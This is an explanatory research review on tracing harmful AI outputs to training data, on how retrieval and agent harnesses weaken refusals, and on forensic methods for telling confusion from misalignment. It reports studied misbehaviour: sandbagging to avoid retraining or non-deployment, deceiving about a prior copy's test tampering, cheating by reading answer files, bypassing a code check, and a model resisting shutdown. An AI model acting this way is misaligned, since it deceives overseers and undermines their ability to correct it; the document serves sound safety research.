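With open training data, an investigator can search for the words of an output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo model and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer:

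1. For each position in the answer, find the longest run of words that also appears in the training data.
2. Keep the longest and most unusual runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents containing each run.
4. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the tool uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. The tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

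Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The model might, for example, have taken the same words from its context.

The tool can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on pieces of code longer than 15 tokens after the researchers renamed the variables. Each new name broke up the matching text, leaving short fragments that appear in many programs.

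### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. They can therefore find examples that share no wording with the output.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. If an investigator increases the importance of example z by a small amount ε, the weights that minimise the total loss move by about −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Multiplying this by the effect of the weights on the behaviour, and dividing by ε, gives:

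influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here φ measures the behaviour, for example as the log probability of a harmful output. Its gradient, ∇φ, shows how quickly φ changes with each weight, and in this example it is minus the gradient of the output's loss. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows the same for the loss on the training example. The Hessian, H, describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse emphasises directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the training data barely constrains the weights there.

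Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇φ = 3, ∇ℓ(z) = −2 and H = 4. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Adding a second copy of z to a set of 1,000 examples corresponds to an ε of about 0.001, so it would raise the log probability by about 0.0015.

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers replace it with a simpler matrix, often using a method called EK-FAC. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* describes work showing that influence functions don't really predict the result of retraining without an example. They come closer to predicting how the finished model would change if it stayed near its current weights and predictions.

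In 2023, researchers led by Roger Grosse and Juhan Bae applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes one case, in which a model said that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about survival instincts and humanlike emotions in AIs. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but each text had only a small effect. The researchers studied only pretrained models, so they did not examine the later stages of training that teach a model to refuse.

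Influence functions can still pick out texts for superficial reasons. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traced a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The standard method picked out training examples about legal terms and tax relief. When the researchers replaced φ with the strength of an "evil" direction in the model's hidden states, the method picked out examples about criminality and conspiracy theories.

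### Removing the flagged examples and retraining

The best way to check an attribution method is to retrain the model without the examples the method flags, then compare it with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

Goodfire looked for the source of the weakness in OLMo 2's preference data. The researchers took prompts that the model had refused before preference training and complied with afterwards, and averaged the difference in hidden states between the two answers. They then ranked preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched that average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

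Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful compliance by 63%, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and leaving out the four worst reduced harmful compliance by 84%. Together with the comparison of checkpoints, these results are strong evidence that mislabelled preference data caused much of the problem.

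Sometimes a very small set of training examples causes an output. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model that sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this error to about 250 examples, out of roughly 940,000, that corrected questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject questions in that format even when the premise was true. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about real inventors, made the error less common.

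In other cases, so many examples have the same effect that removing some of them changes little. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give misaligned answers on other subjects too. They retrained it 12 times for each way of choosing which examples to remove:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
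|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The influence scores were informative, but removing the worst fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. This is another case of overdetermination, but with thousands of training examples instead of a few duplicate web pages.

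The most influential examples also differed between models. On car advice, the correlation between two models' scores was usually 0.3 to 0.6, and on other subjects it was sometimes negative. Between training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85. So an investigator can't simply use scores from a different model.

Planted examples are easier to find. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding harmful examples that researchers had mixed into fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee ran a similar test with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove:

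| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Probe on hidden states | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

They then tried to remove seven habits that OLMo 3 had shown after ordinary fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of flagged examples rarely worked better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feeling", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often.

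Refusal was the exception, because filtering did make it less common. Adding the flagged examples to a set of coding problems also made a model trained on that set refuse more often. Training on coding problems alone produced the other habits to some degree, but did not increase refusals. Rosser and Lee suspect that the earlier model had already learned an assistant character with most of these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brought it out. They used a small version of the training process with 1% of the data, so full-scale training might give different results. But their finding about refusals fits Goodfire's success, which also involved refusals.

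### Knowing something harmful and being willing to say it

A model may give a harmful answer because it learned the information in pretraining and a later stage of training either failed to teach it to refuse or weakened its refusals.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looked for the weights responsible for refusal. The method mixes weights from a base model and a finished model, measures how the mixture behaves, and learns which weights matter most for the chosen behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, returning 1% of the finished model's weights to their earlier values removed most refusals. A measure of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed (from 69.1 to 69.5).

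Post-training had therefore left the harmful knowledge in place and added a tendency to withhold it. The base model also complied with many of the harmful requests when the researchers prompted it to act as an assistant. Other methods removed refusals by changing more than a quarter of the weights, so the selected 1% may not be the only weights involved. The result doesn't identify the training examples that changed those weights.

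If an investigator chooses the probability of a harmful answer as φ, the most influential training examples may simply be about the same subject. To find out why the model didn't refuse, it makes more sense for φ to compare the harmful answer with a refusal to the same prompt, as Goodfire did.

The same gap exists for harmless facts. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect, then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. The model had the right information, but the question seems to have triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

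### Cost and closed training data

Murray and colleagues found similar errors in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but could not trace them because those companies' training data is not public. Developers can investigate their own models, though outsiders cannot repeat these searches without the data. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets caused Claude to make up details from fictional stories about misaligned AIs. After its models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic also said it was fixing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

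Even when the training data is available, searching all of it may take too long. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. At that speed, scoring the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2 would take more than a century on the same hardware. Comparing each example's hidden states with a chosen direction took only 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, but was less reliable when the training examples were about something very different from the harmful behaviour. Finding the responsible stage first and searching only its data is usually more practical. After building the probe, Goodfire searched the preference data in about 12 hours on one GPU, for around $30.

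Outsiders can still compare successive versions of a closed model if the older one remains available. They should supply the whole context themselves through the company's programming interface, because its app may give each version a different system prompt.

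## Does retrieved material make a safe model harmful?

Retrieved documents could make harmful outputs more likely in two ways. They may supply information the model lacks, or their presence may make the model more likely to give information it learned in training. Researchers have tested whether documents weaken a model's refusals by giving the same model harmful requests with and without documents.

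In small open-weight models, a document containing the answer makes harmful answers much more common. Harmless documents on the same topic have raised the rate in some tests and lowered it in others. Some of the harm that researchers have attributed to retrieval may come from the instructions and software that accompany it.

### Safe documents and unsafe answers

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a search program fetched five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and in the main test the researchers instructed the model to use only those paragraphs. They classified the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered unsafely rose from 0.3% without the paragraphs to 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models showed large increases.

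The researchers then checked the paragraphs. They counted a paragraph as unsafe if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B judged it unsafe, and a set of five as unsafe if it contained at least one such paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
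| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

With retrieval switched on, 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from safe documents. This is mainly because safe documents were so common. Out of 10,000 questions, about 9,470 would come with safe documents and produce 748 unsafe answers, while the other 530 would produce 167. An unsafe set was four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer, but replacing every unsafe set with a safe one would lower the overall rate only from 9.2% to about 8%. (The fourfold difference may partly reflect the questions, since most of the unsafe sets were about malware.)

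An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when it had safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it used a document about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases it added harmful information from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents.

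The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to prompts that ask a model to summarise sources. A relevant document may also make the topic seem acceptable, and once the model starts to answer, it draws on whatever it learned in training. Zephyr's results fit this explanation. Its developers had removed much of its safety training, so it rarely refused even without documents, and adding safe ones made almost no difference.

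Even one paragraph changed the models' behaviour, and more paragraphs usually made them less safe. But adding documents also made the prompt longer, introduced the topic in more detail and changed the instructions. The study tried irrelevant documents only with harmless questions, so it can't show which of these changes mattered.

### Testing information, topic and length separately

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles. They then gave 346 of the questions to five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, under four conditions: no document, an article containing the answer, articles on the topic without the answer, and random articles on harmless subjects.

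Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a reference answer and judged whether it conveyed the specific harmful information. The table gives the share of responses that did:

| Model | No document | Article with the answer | On topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
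| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Supplying the article that contains the answer, instead of on-topic articles that don't, had a large effect in every model, from 28 percentage points in Phi to 72 in Ministral. The models may not have known the answer without the article, so this doesn't show that it made them more willing to help. On a separate set of harmless questions, an article with the answer raised Llama's accuracy from 4.5% to 87.8%. Llama's figure on the harmful questions was only 41.3%, which suggests that its safety training still stopped it from giving many answers it could have copied, although the two sets of questions are not directly comparable.

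Comparing on-topic articles with random ones shows the effect of the topic, since neither kind contains the answer. All five models gave accurate harmful answers more often with on-topic articles than with random ones. However, only Phi and Qwen gave them more often with on-topic articles than with no document, and the increases were small.

Comparing random articles with no document tests whether a longer context weakens refusals by itself. Accurate harmful answers became less common in every model when random articles were added, which counts against length as the main cause. But the test is weak, partly because the random articles were sometimes short. In one published example they total about 8,000 characters, compared with 34,000 for the on-topic articles. The models were also told to use their own knowledge when they had no documents, but to use only the documents when they had them.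 That second instruction could reduce harmful answers from memory regardless of what the articles contained.

Much longer contexts can make models refuse more or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. Grok 4 Fast at first refused about 80% of the tasks, but far fewer as the text grew longer. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. At 200,000 tokens Grok also failed at harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not mean that it completed more harmful ones.

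### Accurate answers and harmful answers

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately from accuracy. They counted a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. The harmfulness rates were lower than the accuracy rates, partly because the classifiers did not flag some accurate answers that described historical events or came with a disclaimer about educational use. The classifiers agreed only moderately, so a study that uses only one may get a rather different rate.

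By this measure too, all five models were most harmful with the article that contained the answer and least harmful with random articles. With on-topic articles, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were roughly the same as without documents or lower, while Phi's was slightly higher and Qwen's was clearly higher.

Qwen's accuracy was only 1.4 points higher with on-topic articles than with no document, so many of its additional harmful responses probably contained harmful information other than the reference answer. In one example from the study, the model refused to answer a question about using a weapon when it had no documents. With random articles, it responded only that the documents lacked the information. With on-topic articles, it gave the same response but then listed steps. The on-topic articles had triggered an answer whose content came from the weights.

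### Refusing and lacking the information

A model that gives no harmful answer may be unwilling to help, or it may not have found the information. When Phi-4 was asked about a method of causing fatal accidents and given no documents, it refused because the request was harmful and suggested contacting local authorities. When it was given random articles about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both responses are safe, but the second gives no reason to expect a refusal if a later search finds the answer.

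Random articles can make a model look safer without making it less likely to give a harmful answer when it has the information it needs. Llama gave an accurate harmful answer to 0.3% of the questions with random articles and 41.3% with the right article. Across the models, refusals that cited missing information generally became more common with on-topic articles, and more common still with random ones.

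Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the refusals by their stated reason, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 85% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the reviewers thought the response wasn't a refusal. For example, a response might begin with a statement that the model had no relevant documents and then give an answer from general knowledge.

An and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with Gemma-7B, which seemed unaffected by safe documents. When they gave it harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. None of the other ten models refused more than 4.7%. Gemma-7B was bad at finding answers in documents, so some of its apparent safety could disappear in a more capable model.

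To test whether a model will cause harm when it can, researchers need to make sure it has the necessary information. They can do this by giving it an article that contains the answer, provided the model can use the article.

### Agents that search for themselves

In the tests so far, researchers or a fixed search program chose the documents, whereas a search agent decides whether to search and writes its own queries. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without search tools and found that they refused less often with them. On one set of harmful tasks, Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% without search, 65% with Wikipedia and about 61% with the web. Larger models also refused less with search, though the drop was smaller. On the same tasks, the refusal rate fell from 82% to 24% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and from 91% to 70% for the 27-billion-parameter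 version.

They concluded that the loss of safety was "largely independent of retrieved context itself". In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a single document caused most of the loss, and retrieving many more made little further difference. Better search queries, which raised the share of relevant documents found from 17% to 50%, also had little effect on safety.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The researchers measured search quality on a fact-checking dataset, so the improvement doesn't show whether the documents found for harmful requests contained the answers. They also didn't test an agent that kept its tools and instructions but received random documents. Their results show that the number of documents and the general quality of the search mattered little. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the content of the articles mattered a great deal.

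The two studies also measured different things. An agent can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. On another set of requests, Llama's refusals fell from 98% to 86% when it had access to Wikipedia, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise may lead a model to focus on completing the task. If so, other instructions might make it refuse more often. When they told a web-searching Llama agent to consider ethical and safety concerns, its refusal rate on the first set of tasks rose from 61% to 82%, the same as without search. Gemma's rose from 57% to 78%, still below its 88% without search.

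Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared changes to the documents with changes to the weights. They gave versions of Qwen-2.5-7B 313 harmful requests:

| Set-up | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Model without search | 14.3% |
| Documents always added | 51.0% |
| Agent that chooses whether to search | 27.3% |
| Agent trained further to answer factual questions | 36.3% |
| The trained agent, with unsafe documents removed | 35.2% |
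| The trained agent, with unsafe searches blocked | 31.1% |
| Agent trained for both accuracy and safety | 0.2% |

Filtering the documents barely helped, as the calculation for Llama-3-8B would suggest. Safety training almost eliminated the harmful answers even though search was still available. It worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, which gave harmful answers to 15% of the requests.

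The training also changed what the agent read. The 7-billion-parameter agent searched on 68.6% of these requests after training on factual questions alone, but on only 4.9% after training that included safety. An agent's weights help determine its context, because the agent writes the queries that fetch the documents. Zhan and colleagues found that harmful answers were most common after unsafe queries, but this doesn't prove that the retrieved documents caused them, because a model that writes an unsafe query may already be likely to comply with the request.

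An agent's stored memory can cause similar problems. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that retrieve records of their earlier tasks. In some cases, harmless records turned a safe response into an unsafe one, apparently because the records focused on how to carry out actions.

### Tests on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, and the commercial models in the 2025 studies are now old. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four more recent GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests. They ran each model alone and inside five scientific agent harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools and manages its steps. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in three attempts, without any attempt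 to disguise the request:

| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

The weights are the same within each column, so the harnesses must have caused the large increases for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. None of the harnesses made GPT-6-Luna more harmful in this test, but its explicit refusals fell from 46% of responses without a harness to 9% in DrugAgent. The study doesn't establish what the other responses contained, so some may have been failed attempts to help.

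GPT-6-Luna was also more vulnerable inside the harnesses to an automated attack that kept rephrasing the requests. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests when the model ran alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. Retrieved material probably wasn't the main reason for the increase. When Lee and colleagues disabled Biomni's tools, the attack's success rate fell only from 28% to 22% for GPT-6-Luna, and rose from 56% to 60% for GPT-5.5. They treat these results as exploratory because removing a tool can disrupt the rest of a harness.

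OpenAI reports that its larger model GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison doesn't show how retrieved documents affect either model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their four-condition test because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, and they encourage researchers with internal access to run the test on those models. The rates for small models are a poor substitute for those results. Even in the 2025 Wikipedia test, safe documents raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

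## How do investigators test whether a model was misled or badly disposed?

An agent that does something harmful after reading a document may have misunderstood what its user wanted, or it may have understood and gone ahead anyway, and the two cases need different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was only trying to make a program run faster, but a model that was trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

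The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was acting against the user's intent. A mistake can still reveal a fault in the weights, but a different one that takes different training to correct. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies attributing human-like misalignment to models need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

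### Model forensics

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026), working with two advisers, developed a method for telling mistakes from misalignment. They call it model forensics or model incrimination, although it can also clear a model of suspicion. It has four steps:

1. Read the chain of thought from many runs and list possible reasons for the behaviour.
2. Edit the prompt or the files so that competing explanations predict different results.
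3. Run the model many times on each version and compare the rates.
4. Check the conclusion with other methods, such as questioning the model afterwards.

Investigators can use the chain of thought only as a source of hypotheses, because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour. Context attribution scores can also suggest which passages to edit. Investigators also need to resample, because chance affects every run. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes earlier work that found this randomness to be a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Since nobody knows a model's true reasons, *Model Incrimination* takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

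Investigators can also resample from partway through a run. In one test, models had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and the game's code revealed which file contained the answer. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the file in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers then restarted one of those six runs from the end of the first paragraph of the model's reasoning, which discussed the rules of the game and didn't mention cheating. The model cheated in 25 of 29 restarts. An investigator who reran the model only from that point would greatly overestimate how often it cheats.

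### The funding email

In the most detailed case, Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email from a Myanmar-based drone company seeking investment. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government security agency, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. In most of the others, it improved the email without mentioning the monitoring.

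The researchers then edited the files and the prompt:

| Change to the context | Runs with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless material in place of the surveillance | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Sentence about an unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Statement added that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Statement added that the company's work is lawful | 56% |
| Several factors removed together, including the country | About 3% |

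Removing the ethical content had about twice the effect of the next largest change in the table, and a more thorough edit might have had an even larger effect. The researchers changed the surveillance of people to surveillance of vehicles, but some ethical concern seems to have remained. When they asked Kimi to justify its changes to the email, 26% of the justifications still mentioned ethics, down from 84%.

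Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first made little difference (65% to 59%). It mattered much more after the researchers had removed the main ethical and legal concerns, along with a sentence saying that investors had received only a vague description of the client. The table shows the disclosure rates once the ethical and legal concerns were gone:

| Country | With the sentence about the vague description | Without it |
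|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Changing only the country or only the sentence had little effect, but changing both cut the disclosure rate from 18% to 3%. This is probably another case of overdetermination, with either cue enough to prompt some disclosures. The pattern also holds when measured in odds instead of percentage points. Moving the company to Sweden divided the odds of disclosure by 1.3 in the original version and by 7.6 in the version without the other concerns.

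The researchers also varied the email's recipient. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email was for the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a potential buyer of the company. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for the company's landlords. Singh and Kroiz conclude that Kimi was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information, because a general objection to the surveillance would have produced more similar rates across recipients.

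That explanation is plausible, but the recipients differ in other ways. A board is entitled to see an internal legal review, while there is little reason to discuss clients in a letter to landlords. Replacing investors with landlords also lowered the rate by 54 points, more than removing the ethical content did. Most disclosures seem to have depended on both a troubling fact and a reader to whom it mattered.

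Kimi's own explanations depended on how the researchers asked. Its justifications mentioned protecting investors and obeying the law more often than ethics. When asked to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first. When asked why it had told investors in particular, it chose protecting them over holding the company to account in all 70 cases. The ranking is consistent with the results of editing the legal review, and the 70 answers are consistent with the results of changing the recipient, but without those edits it would be hard to know which answer to believe.

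Each edit kept Kimi's weights fixed, so the changes in its disclosure rate are effects of the context. Kimi never disclosed anything without the surveillance material, so that material was necessary. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed the surveillance even with the same files, so the difference between the two models must come from their weights. The way Kimi's rate varies across contexts is also evidence about its weights. The researchers studied only Kimi in this detail, so other models that disclose may not share its sensitivity to the recipient.

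Kimi might also have behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. It mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved nearly the same in those runs as in the rest. This is only weak evidence that recognising the test had little effect, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

### A note from an earlier copy

In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note from a "previous instance" of itself. According to the note, the earlier copy had made a maths test too easy, to stop people from using the results to choose a model for autonomous weapons. On a later form, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs to a question about whether anything had seemed suspicious. The rate fell to 7.4% when the researchers changed the note to attribute the tampering to a whistleblowing developer. The same change at most halved the rate in the other models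 compared.

The note's supposed author was therefore an important part of the context, and R1's unusual sensitivity to it came from the weights. A possible reason is that R1 often argued in its chain of thought that it should act consistently with the earlier copy because they were the same model. The researchers considered whether R1 trusted its own notes more, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

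The investigators then regenerated R1's reasoning, rejecting and resampling any sentence that relied on who wrote the note. Deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences contributed to the behaviour but don't account for most of it. Removing the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note also made R1 deceive less often, so its apparent tendency to be consistent depended partly on that line inviting it.

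### The dispute over deliberate underperformance

Singh and Kroiz also adapted a test from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The prompt tells a model that the developers want to find out whether they can deploy it. A documentation file adds that they won't deploy a model that scores above 50% in arithmetic, and will instead train it to forget the subject. R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. When the researchers reversed the rule to penalise low scores, R1 underperformed in only about 1% of runs.

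R1's chain of thought often showed confusion about what the user wanted. R1 combined the sentence about deployment with the 50% rule and concluded that its task was to score low enough to be deployed. This suggests an explanation other than self-preservation, which might also lead a model to fail on purpose to avoid retraining.

To remove this confusion, the researchers deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation, and tried two changes to the section on consequences. In one version, they labelled the section as a comment for developers that models should ignore. In the other, they moved it to a log of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. R1's rate of underperformance fell to about 6% with the comment and 4.2% with the log, and o3's fell to as low as zero. In a companion post, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh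 concluded that the underperformance of both models was "entirely an artifact of confusion about user intent".

Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of o3 in a similar test, disagreed about o3. He argued that some combination of edits will almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, so this doesn't show that the model was merely misled. He also warned that models often reason their way to the conclusion that the user wanted whatever they are about to do, so an investigator who readily accepts confusion as an explanation could miss real misconduct.

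Schoen's own evidence came from changing the stated consequences. If o3 had simply taken the documentation as an instruction to score low, the type of penalty should have made little difference. Instead, o3 underperformed when it stood to lose deployment or knowledge, but not when the researchers substituted control consequences. One of the forensics authors replied that confusion could explain this too, because only a penalty about deployment conflicts with a prompt about deployment. Schoen then ran prompts without the sentence about deployment, 200 times for each version. Under many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed significantly when threatened with losing deployment or knowledge, but it never did so with the control consequences.

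The author accepted that these results answered the objection. The forensics team also regretted the wording of its conclusion and acknowledged that it had not investigated o3 rigorously, had no access to o3's full chain of thought, and should have discussed the earlier study. It still defended the edits as evidence, because it had developed them for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged rather than searching for a version that would clear o3.

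Schoen agreed that o3's behaviour in the team's own version of the test was consistent with confusion. He claimed only that a wish to avoid the consequences explained some of o3's underperformance, and made no claim about R1. Both sides warned against concluding too quickly that a model is either misaligned or confused.

Schoen has the stronger case on o3, because his test changed the suspected motive directly. His results are also compatible with the team's. The ambiguous instructions may have made a low score seem acceptable, while the threatened consequences gave o3 a motive to score low. If so, removing either could stop the behaviour, as in the builder example. For R1, confusion remains the best explanation, but nobody in the exchange had yet tested R1 with different consequences and without the sentence about deployment.

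### What makes an edit a fair test

From building more than 20 test environments, Kroiz and Singh drew five principles:

- The behaviour should have several plausible causes.
- It should be surprising, given what is known about the model's training.
- The user's instructions should have one clear meaning.
- Nothing in the setting should push the model towards the behaviour.
- The setting should be realistic.

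The last three also apply to edits, since every edit creates a new setting that the model has to interpret.

An edit meant to clarify the instructions may not change how the model understands them. The researchers first added a sentence to the underperformance test saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability in mathematics. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its chain of thought, it often acknowledged the sentence and then argued that a low score was still necessary for deployment. An investigator who had not read this reasoning might have concluded that confusion was not the cause.

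An edit should also avoid telling the model how to behave. If the researchers had ordered R1 not to underperform, a higher score would have shown only that R1 follows orders. The comment telling models to ignore the section on consequences comes close to doing this. It might reduce confusion, but it might also make a model give less weight to the threat, and then the result would fit either explanation. Using two different edits helps only if they don't share a flaw, and the log of past changes may share this one because it also indicated that the developers didn't want models to consider the consequences.

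Unrealistic settings can introduce new causes of the behavior being studied. In the number-guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt described a serious evaluation and 56.5% when it described a casual game. But the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The 20-point drop therefore probably understates how much describing the evaluation as serious increased cheating.

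In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) keep a model's response fixed and measure how an edit to the prompt changes the probability of each next token. This shows where in the reasoning the edit has an effect, even if the model never mentions what was edited. They used the method to study how a suggestion in the prompt influenced two small models. An investigator could use it to check whether an edit affects only the reasoning about the suspected cause or also has side effects elsewhere.

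The country result in the funding email shows why investigators should test edits both separately and together. They should also report every edit they tried, because anyone who tries enough edits will eventually find one that appears to work. Karvonen and colleagues recorded every experiment in their automated investigations, which cost about $1 to $2 each. When they used the results to test predictions, they counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by 15 or less. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once.

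One study suggests that reading a model's internal states can't yet replace experiments that test edits directly. The researchers gave an AI agent three tools for interpreting hidden states and asked it to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than those it made from the transcript alone.

Investigators can also edit the scenario to test what each explanation predicts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which a check stopped Kimi K2 Thinking from saving its work because the existing code contained errors. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task, it would be expected to recommend leaving the errors at least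 sometimes when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

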